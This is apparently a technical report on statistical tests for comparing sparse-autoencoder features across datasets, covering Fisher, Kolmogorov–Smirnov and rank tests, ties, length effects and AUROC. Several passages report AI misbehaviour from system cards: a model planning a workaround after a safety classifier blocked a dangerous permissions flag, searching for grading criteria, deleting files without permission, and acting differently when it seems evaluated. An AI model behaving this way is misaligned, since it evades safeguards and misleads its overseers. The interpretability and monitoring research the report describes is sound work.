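# Comparing sparse-autoencoder features between two datasets: significance tests, multiple comparisons and probe AUROC on small samples

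## Sparse-autoencoder features and the question the tests answer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features are non-zero only when the text contains something a person could name, such as a mention of dogs or a clarifying question. To compare a model's outputs with a set of reference documents, researchers pass both through the same SAE, record which features are non-zero for each document, and look for those that are non-zero more often in one set. The comparison involves tens of thousands of features and sometimes only a few dozen documents, so researchers can easily mistake a chance difference between the samples for a property of the model.

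### From text to features

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes an activation vector for each token, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A single entry in this vector rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than its vector has entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

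It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector x into the longer vector f(x):

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc has one row per feature. Multiplying that row with x measures how far x points in the feature's direction, b_enc shifts the result, and the function σ sets weak results to zero. What remains is the feature's value on that token, and the feature fires if the value is above zero. The decoder then adds up one direction per firing feature, each weighted by its value. In training, the network minimises a loss with two terms:

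‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term counts the non-zero entries of f(x), and λ sets the penalty for each one, so the network learns to reconstruct x from few features. Nobody specifies in advance what a feature should respond to; researchers label features afterwards by looking at the text on which they fire. Many papers use the word "latent" for what this report calls a feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does so to reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model itself supposedly represents.

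The choice of σ affects how often features are counted as firing. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalized the sum of the values instead of the number that were nonzero. A JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes everything below it. A TopK rule keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so a feature can be zero just because other features on the same token were larger. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for converting the TopK SAEs in *Llama Scope* to a fixed threshold after training.

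As for size, the SAEs that researchers now download mostly have between 16,000 and a million features.

- In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team encodes activation vectors of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, 16 times as many, and keeps 50 or 100 of them per token.
- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16K and 65K features that average 80 or 160 firings per token.
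- Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one set of SAEs, recommends 64k or 256k features for general use, with 30 to 60 firing.

In the papers, L0 denotes this average number of firing features per token. An SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire released for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536 features and an L0 of 121, so about 0.18% of its features fire on an average token.

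### What the data look like

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Goodfire SAE to compare the outputs of different chatbots. One "reader" model, Llama, processes all the documents and the SAE encodes Llama's activations, so they did not need a separate SAE for each chatbot. For each feature, they took the largest value on any token in the document, which is one of several ways to reduce token values to a single document value. Each document becomes a row of 65,536 numbers.

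Suppose a researcher has 40 outputs from a model and 40 reference documents, and treats them in this way. The result is a table of 80 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 5.2 million entries. One column stands out. Its feature fires in 14 of the outputs and in 4 of the references:

| | Fires | Does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Reference documents | 4 | 36 | 40 |

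Most of the rest of the table is empty, though less so than the figure of 0.18% suggests, because a document's row collects the firings of all its tokens. At 121 firings per token, a document of 270 tokens would fill less than half its row even if no feature fired twice. Features do repeat across tokens, so real rows are emptier. Longer documents fill more of their row, so a difference in length between the two datasets will show up as a difference in features.

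The columns are very uneven. With 121 firings per token spread over 65,536 features, the average feature fires on about one token in 540, but few features are close to average. McDougall and colleagues counted firings over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most features fire rarely, with a long tail of frequent ones. Some features never fire in a given sample. He, Shu and colleagues considered it satisfactory for about 10% of features to be silent over 100,000 tokens. *Qwen-Scope* reports negligible numbers of dead features at the end of training for almost all its SAEs, so the share depends on how the developers train. A sample of eighty 500-token documents has only 40,000 tokens, so it will leave more columns blank than a larger sample would. At the other extreme, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines "dense" features as those that fire on more than 10%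 of tokens. Such a feature fires in practically every document of a few hundred tokens, so comparing how many documents it fires in cannot reveal a difference, though comparing its values still might.

Goodfire removed toxic features from its SAE before release, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. A researcher who uses this SAE to compare harmful content in two datasets may find no difference because the relevant features were removed.

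### Null hypothesis, p-value, effect size, power and AUROC

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both samples come from the same distribution, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) write as "P = Q" in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. For the feature above, the null hypothesis is that model outputs and reference documents are equally likely to make it fire, so the difference between 14 and 4 is due to chance.

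The researcher fixes a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and computes a statistic that is small when the samples are similar and large when they differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the feature fires on 18 of the 80 documents. If someone dealt those 80 documents at random into two piles of 40, the 18 would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time. Fisher's exact test uses this calculation. So p ≈ 0.014, and a researcher who had picked this feature before seeing any data would reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. This does not mean the null hypothesis has a 1.4% chance of being true, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that it is true.

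Effect size is how large the difference is, regardless of the number of documents. The simplest measure is the gap in firing frequency, which here is 35% minus 10%, or 25 percentage points. Some researchers prefer a ratio. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) adds 0.01 to both frequencies before dividing, so that features that never fire in one dataset don't produce infinite values. In the example, this gives 0.36/0.11, or about 3.3. With ten times as many documents and the same frequencies (140 of 400 against 40 of 400), both measures would stay the same, but the p-value would fall below one in a billion.

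Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. It depends on the true difference, which nobody knows, so researchers have to assume one. If the true firing frequencies were 35% and 10%, Fisher's exact test on 40 and 40 documents would detect the difference at the 0.05 level about 72% of the time. If they were 20% and 10%, it would detect it about one time in six. Sparsity lowers power further. A feature that fires in only five of the 80 documents cannot reach p < 0.05 with this test even if all five are model outputs (p ≈ 0.055). A large part of any SAE's features may be that rare in so small a sample, and a non-significant result for such a feature gives almost no information about whether its true firing frequencies differ.

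AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Suppose model outputs are the positives, and each document scores 1 if the feature fires and 0 if not. There are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs of an output and a reference. The output scores higher in 14 × 36 = 504 of them, the reference scores higher in 26 × 4 = 104, and the remaining 992 are ties, so the AUROC is (504 + 496)/1,600 = 0.625. Replacing the ones with the feature's actual values would barely change the AUROC. The feature fires in neither document in 936 of the tied pairs, so only the other 56 ties can be broken, and the AUROC stays between 0.61 and 0.64. A feature that doesn't fire in most of the documents cannot separate outputs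 from references well, even if its values perfectly separate the few documents in which it fires.

### Three questions and the tests that fit them

Researchers who compare two datasets may want to know whether the datasets differ at all, which features differ, or how well a classifier could tell which dataset a new document came from. These questions call for different tests, and the answer to one is often a poor guide to the others.

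| Question | Null hypothesis | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the datasets differ at all? | All 80 documents come from one distribution | A permutation test on the whole table, or a classifier's accuracy on held-out documents | One p-value |
| Which features differ? | One per feature, 65,536 in all | A Kolmogorov–Smirnov, rank or frequency test on each column, corrected for the number of tests | A list of features |
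| Can a classifier tell new documents apart? | AUROC of 0.5, if a test is wanted | AUROC on documents that had no part in training or selection | An AUROC with a margin of error |

The classical tests suit single columns because, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab note, they work well only on one-dimensional data. The t-test compares means, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares average ranks, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole cumulative distributions. Running one of these tests on each of the 65,536 columns can show which features differ, provided the researcher controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features declared different. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticizes the common practice of correlating features with labels because it does not control this rate. Ranking features is also common. Jiang and colleagues subtract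 each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other and keep the largest differences, which ranks features by effect size without a p-value. They had a thousand or more prompts per comparison and then had a language model check the resulting hypotheses against the responses. With 40 documents on each side, the same ranking would put many features near the top by chance.

The list of significant features can also be empty when the datasets do differ, because hundreds of shifts may each be too small to reach significance but together make a clear difference across the whole table. To detect such a difference, Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the documents by dataset, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part to predict the labels, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the null hypothesis is true, the classifier should do no better than chance, and the number of correct answers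 follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 40 of the 80 documents held out, it would need 26 correct answers, or 65%, to reach p < 0.05.

This reduces power considerably on a small sample, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls such tests unsuitable for small datasets because only part of the sample goes into the test statistic. In the running example, suppose the classifier learns the rule "model output if the feature fires" and that this rule is right 62.5% of the time, as it is on the 80 documents (14 + 36 = 50 correct). Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation then gives a power of about 0.47 with 40 held-out documents. Fisher's exact test on all 80 documents had a power of 0.72 for the same true difference, even though it was two-sided. The classifier also has to find the rule among 65,536 columns with only 40 training documents. If it fails to distinguish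 two datasets using 80 documents, that is therefore weak evidence that they are alike. However, a classifier may pick up differences spread over many features, which a test of one column would miss.

A successful classifier shows that the datasets differ, but it does not supply the list of features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading its weights to see which inputs matter most, which is a reasonable way to form hypotheses. But if two features fire in the same documents, a classifier can separate the datasets using either one and give the other a weight of zero, even though both differ between the datasets. A feature on the list may also not be meaningful. In one test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 96 of the 100 features with the highest frequency ratios responded mainly to particular tokens.

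Telling new documents apart is the most demanding of the three. A feature can pass its test easily and still be nearly useless as a detector. The one in the example does not activate in 26 of the 40 model outputs. Its AUROC of 0.625 also comes from the same 80 documents in which the researcher noticed it. If the researcher noticed it because it had the widest gap among 65,536 features, part of that gap is probably due to chance, and we should expect a lower AUROC on new documents.

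## Building two comparable datasets and one number per document

A test that compares one number per document can show that two datasets differ, but the difference may come from the prompts, the length of the texts or the file format. The researcher has to deal with these causes while building the datasets, because correcting the p-value later will not remove them.

### The reference set

If the 40 outputs answer coding questions and the 40 references are news articles, thousands of features may differ, and many of them will relate to code. Using the same prompts on both sides removes most differences in topic. Jiang and colleagues compared ten models' responses to the same 1,000 chat prompts, and *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses 3,573 prompts, each with a concealing and a confessing response.

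Shared prompts also make the comparison more precise. If a feature's document values have variance σ² in both datasets, and its values for the two responses to a prompt have correlation r, the average difference over n prompts has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of prompts would, but the test only benefits if it uses the pairs.

If the claim is that a model writes differently from people, the reference documents should be written by people, ideally in answer to the same prompts and at a similar length. If the claim is about one particular model, the reference documents should come from other models, because any chatbot might differ from people in the same way. Jiang and colleagues take each feature's frequency in the target model and subtract its highest frequency among the nine other models, so a feature ranks high only if it is more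 common in the target than in every other model.

System prompts need the same care. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 2,000 programming problems with the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]", with "[You are being deployed in production]", and with no system prompt. Compared with no prompt, the evaluation prompt raised the share of responses that state the problem's objective by 23.4 percentage points and the share with a structured, step-by-step solution by 22.3 points. The deployment prompt also raised the share that break the problem into steps by 18.2 points and the share that announce a plan by 17.1 points. Much of the change may therefore come from having any prompt of this kind. Comparing the two prompted sets with each other would isolate the effect of "being evaluated".

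Ordinary use can be a poor reference for the same reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test, in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits and about 0.3% of some 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. Anthropic detected these signs with a tool that describes activations in words, not with SAE features. The audits included threats of shutdown and discoveries of unethical conduct, which are rare in coding sessions. Anthropic notes that false positives could be more common in real deployments with higher stakes, so the gap may partly reflect the subject matter.

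A dataset built to have one known difference can contain others. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on responses in different tones, but their paper gives two accounts of how the responses were made. In one, GPT-4o rewrites 500 existing responses in 13 tones. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 500 prompts under a system prompt for each tone. Rewriting keeps most of the content fixed, whereas new answers can differ in content as well as tone. For instance, the "safety-conscious" prompt includes an instruction not to answer harmful questions, so the responses generated with it probably include more refusals.

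Formatting differences are easier to overlook. One of the largest differences that Jiang and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-120B is a 35.4-point excess of garbled special characters, which could come from the model or from the software that saved its responses. Before encoding anything, a researcher should clean both datasets the same way and decide whether markdown, headings and special characters are part of the question.

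### What a difference in length does

Length deserves its own check because it affects nearly every feature. Suppose a feature fires on a share q of tokens, independently and equally often in both datasets. A document of n tokens then contains at least one firing with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 1,400, the chance that the feature fires at least once is 10% for a document of 150 tokens and 35% for one of 600. These match the frequencies in the running example, where the feature fires in 4 of the 40 references and 14 of the 40 outputs. If the outputs were four times as long as the references, length alone could explain the gap.

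Length also affects the maximum value. Suppose a feature is active on most tokens and its values are drawn independently from the same distribution in both datasets. If a reference has 150 tokens and an output has 600, the largest of the 750 values is equally likely to be at any position, so it is in the output with probability 600/750. The maximum would therefore distinguish outputs from references with an AUROC of 0.80, even though they differ only in length. Values on real tokens are not independent, so the effect will usually be smaller, but in the same direction.

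The mean over tokens has no such upward drift, but it varies less among long documents than among short ones. A test that compares whole distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, may detect this difference.

One remedy is to cut all documents to the same number of tokens, but this removes the endings of the longer ones, where the difference may be. The largest difference Jiang and colleagues found for Grok-4 was an offer of further help, often in the closing line. Matching each output with a reference of similar length avoids this problem but discards documents without a match. An upper limit on length is not enough. Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts under 2,048 tokens, because of a limit in Goodfire's software, but within that limit one model could still write five times as much as another. If a model writes longer answers, it is better to report that as a finding in its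 own right than as a long list of features.

### Whose activations to read

Researchers comparing several chatbots usually run the chatbots' text through a separate reader model, as Jiang and colleagues did. This works even when the chatbots' weights are secret, and it puts both datasets into the same 65,536 columns. The features describe the text as the reader model represents it, so they can show that one chatbot asks more clarifying questions, but not what that chatbot computed while writing.

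To use the activations of the model under study, the researcher needs that model and an SAE trained on it. Anthropic trained one on a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript, a safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features related to evasion and secrecy fired on the plan, although its text mentions neither. This suggests that a model's own activations carry information beyond its words. However, a separate model reading the same passage might also infer secrecy. Researchers would have to run both models on the same transcripts to measure how much the original model's activations add.

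A model's activations on each token depend on all the tokens before it. To recover the activations the model had while writing, the researcher has to supply the original prompt and then pool over the response only. The references have to be processed the same way, because if only the outputs have a prompt, it can influence every token on that side of the comparison.

If two versions of one model each have their own SAE, column 12,000 in one table does not correspond to column 12,000 in the other. Using a single SAE for both versions keeps the columns aligned, but a feature may play a different role in each. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how strongly features fire.

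Another approach is to hold the text fixed. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, passed the same text through two language models and recorded the probability each assigned to every word. They combined these two numbers with a 768-number description of the word in its context, made by a third model, and trained an SAE with 3,000 features on the result. They kept a feature if the two models' probabilities for its words differed by a median of more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Both models score the same words, so there can be no difference in topic or length. But the method shows which text each model predicts better, which may not be the text it would write.

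The model and SAE used to read the documents also limit which differences can turn up. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, and recovered the known differences notably less well. The SAE with 65,000 features did better than the one with 16,000. In a related test, they planted Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection. They could not find the pattern with the smaller SAE, probably because none of its feature labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic.

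### From token values to a document value

Four ways of pooling are common: the maximum, the mean, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and whether it fires at all. They can rank two documents differently by how much of a feature each has. For example, suppose documents A and B each have 100 tokens. The feature has a value of 8 on one token in A and a value of 2 on twenty tokens in B, and it is zero on all the others.

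| Document value | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Share of tokens firing | 1% | 20% |
| Fired or not | 1 | 1 |

The maximum suits properties that matter even if they occur only once, such as a threat or a leaked password, but a single odd token can decide the value. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model that labels their features to ignore firings on the end-of-text token. It makes sense to also exclude such tokens from pooling, especially if only one dataset contains them. The mean and the share suit properties that run through a text, such as a formal tone, but they dilute brief events. A single firing with a value of 8 in a 1,000-token document gives a mean of 0.008.

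The yes-or-no record is easy to interpret and insensitive to extreme values, but researchers need to know the exact rule behind it to reproduce a result. Jiang and colleagues count documents with more than one activated token in their main text, but documents with at least one in their appendix. If firings were independent, the first rule would count about 7% of 600-token documents for the feature that fires on 1 token in 1,400, and the second would count 35%. Real firings tend to cluster, which would narrow this gap.

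The choice of pooling unit also matters. In one set of simulated audits, Anthropic found some sign of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns. It found unverbalized awareness in 28.7% of conversation branches, each of which can hold many turns, and in over half of complete investigations, although Anthropic thinks closing conversations about the test itself account for some of the last figure.

### Averaging before or after encoding

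"The mean" can refer to two calculations. The researcher can encode every token and average the feature's values, or average the activation vectors and encode the result. These can give different numbers because the encoder sets weak results to zero, which makes it nonlinear.

Suppose a feature's row in the encoder gives 4 on one token and −2 on another, and its bias is −2. With a ReLU, the feature's values are 4 − 2 = 2 on the first token and 0 on the second, so their average is 1. If the researcher averages the activations before encoding them, the row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the bias brings this to −1, and the ReLU returns 0, so the feature no longer appears in the result. With a ReLU, averaging before encoding never gives a larger value than averaging afterwards.

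With a JumpReLU, averaging activations before encoding can give a higher feature value than encoding each token and then averaging. For example, suppose the threshold is 2 and two tokens score 4 and 1 with no bias. Encoding first gives 4 and 0, which average to 2. Averaging first gives 2.5, which stays at 2.5 because it is above the threshold. An ordinary SAE also isn't trained on averaged activations, so its output on them may be unreliable.

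*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) deals with this by training the SAE on the mean activation over a span of tokens, without changing the architecture. Averaging smooths away whatever varies from token to token, such as the current word, and leaves what is constant over the span. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe training a token-level SAE and a turn-averaged SAE on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then giving both a conversation in which the assistant answers a number puzzle incorrectly. The strongest token-level features related to digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

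Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two kinds of features. Using only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with token-level features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. Asked which set described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary, but they suggest that turn-averaged features are better for finding differences in general character, and token-level features for finding differences in particular phrases.

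The turn-averaged SAE also helps when comparing two datasets because it gives each turn about the same number of active features regardless of length, whereas a token-level SAE adds more with every token. This should remove much of the effect of length on firing frequency, though an average over 600 tokens is still less noisy than one over 150.

### What counts as one observation

Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a style, so the second token adds less information than the first. In the running example, 40 outputs of 500 tokens each contain 20,000 tokens. Testing tokens instead of documents would therefore not give 20,000 independent samples.

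The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is the correlation between a feature's values on two random tokens from the same document. If each value has variance σ², the mean of m tokens from one document has variance

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect, the number by which dependence multiplies the variance. With 500 tokens per document and ρ = 0.05, it is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. The 20,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 770 independent tokens, or 19 per document. The number of effective tokens per document cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so increasing the effective sample size by much would require more documents, not longer ones.

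A test that doesn't account for this underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 5.1, the square root of 25.95. If there is no real difference, a test at the 0.05 level will reject the null hypothesis about 70% of the time. Even with ρ = 0.01, the false-positive rate would be about 42%. ρ varies between features and is easy to estimate from the data, but pooling to one number per document makes estimating it unnecessary.

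Single-cell genomics has the same problem, because one donor or animal supplies many cells. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair et al., 2021) found that widely used methods that treat cells as independent can report hundreds of differing genes when there is no biological difference. Methods that first combine the cells from each donor or animal did better. In an SAE comparison, documents correspond to donors and tokens to cells.

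Pooling tokens does not remove correlation between documents. Suppose the 40 outputs are five samples from each of eight prompts, and the correlation between samples from the same prompt is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 40 outputs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. If the references have the same structure but come from other prompts, a simple z-test of the gap between 14 and 4 gives p ≈ 0.007 when it treats the documents as independent and p ≈ 0.07 when corrected for the design effect. With the same budget, it would be better to take one sample from each of 40 prompts. If several samples per prompt already exist, the researcher can average them into one value per prompt or use a permutation test that shuffles the dataset labels within prompts.

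The right unit also depends on how broadly the conclusion should apply. Anthropic computed some of its confidence intervals across scenarios and others across repeated samples from a single transcript. The second kind of interval can be very narrow and still give no information about what the model would do in another situation.

Researchers can check the method by running the whole analysis on two groups with no true difference. They make these groups by randomly splitting the references in half, keeping documents from the same prompt together. If many features come out significant, something is wrong with the unit of analysis or the test. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal that does not yet have data, suggests measuring noise in a similar way, by comparing the features of several texts that one author wrote on different days in response to the same prompt.

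### From frequency gaps to claims about models

Jiang and colleagues provide the most complete published example of such a comparison. They rank features by the gap in firing frequency between the two datasets, drop those with a gap below 3 percentage points, and keep at most 200. For each remaining feature, a language model writes a new label from ten documents in which the feature fires and ten in which it does not. Using another prompt, they condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response asks for more context". A language model then judges whether each hypothesis applies to each response, and Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if its frequency differs between the datasets by more than 1 percentage point.

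They first tried the ranking on datasets with known differences, and GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched them (1 for the same, 0.5 for related, 0 for unrelated). The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for tones. Asking GPT-5 to describe the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

The differences between chatbots were large. Grok-4 offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the runner-up, and asked for clarifying details 45.6 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 50.9 points more often than the next model. When Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's check at a higher rate than hypotheses from two methods that used only language models. When they compared two datasets, the rates were similar.

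The SAE method also used fewer tokens to compare ten models, 3.5 million against 25.3 and 27.5 million for the other two methods, mainly because the SAE encodes each response once and can reuse the result. The difference was smaller for a single pair of models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, where the SAE method used 0.7 million tokens, about half as many as the other two methods (1.3 and 1.7 million).

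Jiang and colleagues report no significance test for any of these differences. This hardly matters for the largest ones. With 1,000 responses from each model, the standard error of a difference is at most about 2.2 points if the responses are independent, so a gap of 46 points cannot plausibly be due to chance. It matters more for differences near their thresholds. If a feature fires in half of all responses from both models, a gap of 3 points or more will appear by chance about 18% of the time. For a property that common, the 1-point threshold for a valid hypothesis is less than half a standard error, and one of the hypotheses they list as valid has a difference of 1.2 points.

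The judge reads the same responses that produced the ranking, so it can show that a label describes a real difference between those two sets of texts, but not that new responses would differ in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues look for features that became more frequent with each of five successive OpenAI models. If frequencies only fluctuated at random, about 1 feature in 120 would rise at every step, or up to 546 of 65,536. They then kept the 50 with the largest total increase, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not establish how likely chance is. With 40 documents on each side, the 3-point threshold would exclude almost nothing, since one document changes a frequency by 2.5 points.

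AI companies use such comparisons on their own models, often to find transcripts worth reading. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sampled transcripts during post-training, and took each feature's maximum per transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning clusters. In one transcript found this way, the model searched the file system for grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature fired.

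This works as a filter because a false alarm only wastes some reading time. Used as a measurement, it would have the problems described above. For example, a transcript four times as long as those in the calibration set would exceed the threshold about 4% of the time instead of 1%, if its tokens were independent and otherwise similar. A small reference set also can't supply a 1% threshold, because the highest of 40 values lies, on average, at only about the 98th percentile.

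Companies also compare snapshots of a model over time. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found features related to evaluations firing more often as the post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on. The reference here is an earlier version of the same model, so it matters whether a feature keeps its role during training.

The most closely matched datasets in the Mythos Preview card come from a study of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic compared the turns just before such an action with the turns just before a harmless stretch of reasoning in otherwise similar transcripts. Instead of SAE features, it used directions in the activations that represent emotions and character traits. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, while those for negative emotions and rigour were less active. Anthropic had earlier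 added such directions to the model's activations and measured how often it acted destructively. Adding directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding those for negative emotions or rigour made them less common, so in this case the comparison agreed with the experiment.

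## Testing a single feature: Kolmogorov–Smirnov, rank and frequency tests

The running feature fires in 14 of 40 model outputs and 4 of 40 reference documents. Standard tests on these 80 values give p-values from 0.009 to 0.165. Most of this spread arises because the feature is zero in 62 of the 80 documents, while some common formulas assume that no two values are equal. The rest arises because some tests use only how often the feature fires, while others also use how strongly it fires.

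All these tests assume that the documents are independent and that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the data.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two cumulative curves. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of model outputs with a document value of at most x, and G(x) the same share for the references. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

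D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

At x = 0, F is 26/40 = 0.65 and G is 36/40 = 0.90, so D is at least 0.25. If the feature fires more weakly in all four references than in any of the 14 outputs, D rises to 14/40 = 0.35, the gap at the strongest reference. If the feature fires with similar strength in both datasets, D is exactly 0.25 about 73% of the time, so 0.25 is the natural value to use.

With n documents in one dataset and m in the other, a large-sample formula puts the 5% cutoff for D at

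1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

With 40 observations from each dataset, the approximate 5% critical value of D is 1.36 × √(80/1,600) ≈ 0.30. D moves in steps of 1/40, so the p-value also changes in steps, as *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out. The exact p-value is about 0.054 at D = 0.300 and 0.029 at D = 0.325, so D must reach 0.325 for significance at the 5% level. The observed D of 0.25 gives p ≈ 0.165, so a researcher relying on this p-value would conclude that the feature shows no significant difference.

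### Fisher's exact test and the problem of ties

Fisher's exact test uses only the counts. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, a random split of the documents puts k of the 18 firings among the outputs with probability

C(40, k) × C(40, 18 − k) / C(80, 18)

This probability is 0.60% for k = 14 and 0.11% for k = 15, and the larger values of k add about 0.01%. The total is 0.72%, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 1.4%. The same 80 documents therefore give p ≈ 0.014 with Fisher's test and p ≈ 0.165 with the KS test, even though both tests measure the gap between 35% and 10%.

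The KS p-value is too high for these data because the usual derivation assumes continuous distributions, which never produce two equal values (Viehmann, 2021, *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*). With 80 different values, the curves can be far apart at 79 places, and the formula allows for a large chance gap at any of them. With 62 zeros and 18 different positive values, there are only 18 such places. A gap of 0.25 therefore occurs by chance less often than the formula assumes.

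The remedy is to compute the p-value from the data with ties included. In *ks.test*, a bug report for the statistics language R, Waterhouse (2009) defined this p-value as the probability that randomly dividing the pooled values into two sets of the same sizes gives a D at least as large as the observed one. For the running feature, it is about 0.020 if the 18 positive values all differ. If the researcher records only whether the feature fires, it is 0.014, the same as Fisher's p-value, because D is then the difference between the two firing frequencies.

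The usual formula is even less accurate for rare features. If a feature fires in 12 outputs and no references, D is 0.30 and the formula gives p ≈ 0.054, whereas Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.0002. D cannot exceed the higher of the two firing frequencies, so a feature that fires in fewer than 13 of the 40 documents on each side can never be significant at the 5% level by the usual formula. With Fisher's test, six firings on one side and none on the other are significant at that level (p ≈ 0.026).

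Which p-value a researcher gets depends on the software:

- SciPy's *ks_2samp*, the usual choice in Python, assumes continuous distributions. By default it attempts what it calls an exact p-value if both samples have fewer than 10,000 values, but this is exact only without ties. For the running feature it would be 0.165.
- R Documentation's *ks.test* describes an exact calculation that allows for ties if the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000. For 40 against 40 the product is 1,600. In the manual's example, with samples of five and seven values and several ties, the p-value is 0.24. The formula for untied data would give 0.55.
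- CRAN's *Package 'KSgeneral'*, an add-on for R, handles ties in samples of any size.
- Hipparchus, a Java library, breaks ties in small samples by adding small random numbers. This puts the zeros in an arbitrary order, which is a poor solution when most of the values are zeros.

If the software does not handle ties, the researcher can shuffle the dataset labels many times and recompute D each time. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) recommends this version of the KS test for small samples and non-continuous data, and both conditions usually apply to SAE document values.

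### The Mann–Whitney test and AUROC

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses the statistic U, which equals the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one output and one reference. The test therefore also assesses whether the AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

For the running feature, U is 0.625 × 1,600 = 1,000 if the firing strengths are alike. Under the null hypothesis, U has a mean of 800. Without ties, its variance is nm(n + m + 1)/12 = 10,800, so its standard deviation is 103.9. The observed U is 200/103.9 = 1.92 standard deviations above the mean, which gives p ≈ 0.054.

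This calculation again ignores the zeros. If t values are equal, the variance becomes

(nm/12) × [(n + m + 1) − (t³ − t)/((n + m)(n + m − 1))]

with one such subtraction for each group of equal values. For t = 62 the variance falls from 10,800 to about 5,773 and the standard deviation to 76.0. The observed U is now 2.63 standard deviations above the average, and p ≈ 0.009. The AUROC is the same in both calculations. What changes is how far it would stray from 0.5 by chance, and it strays less when most pairs are ties.

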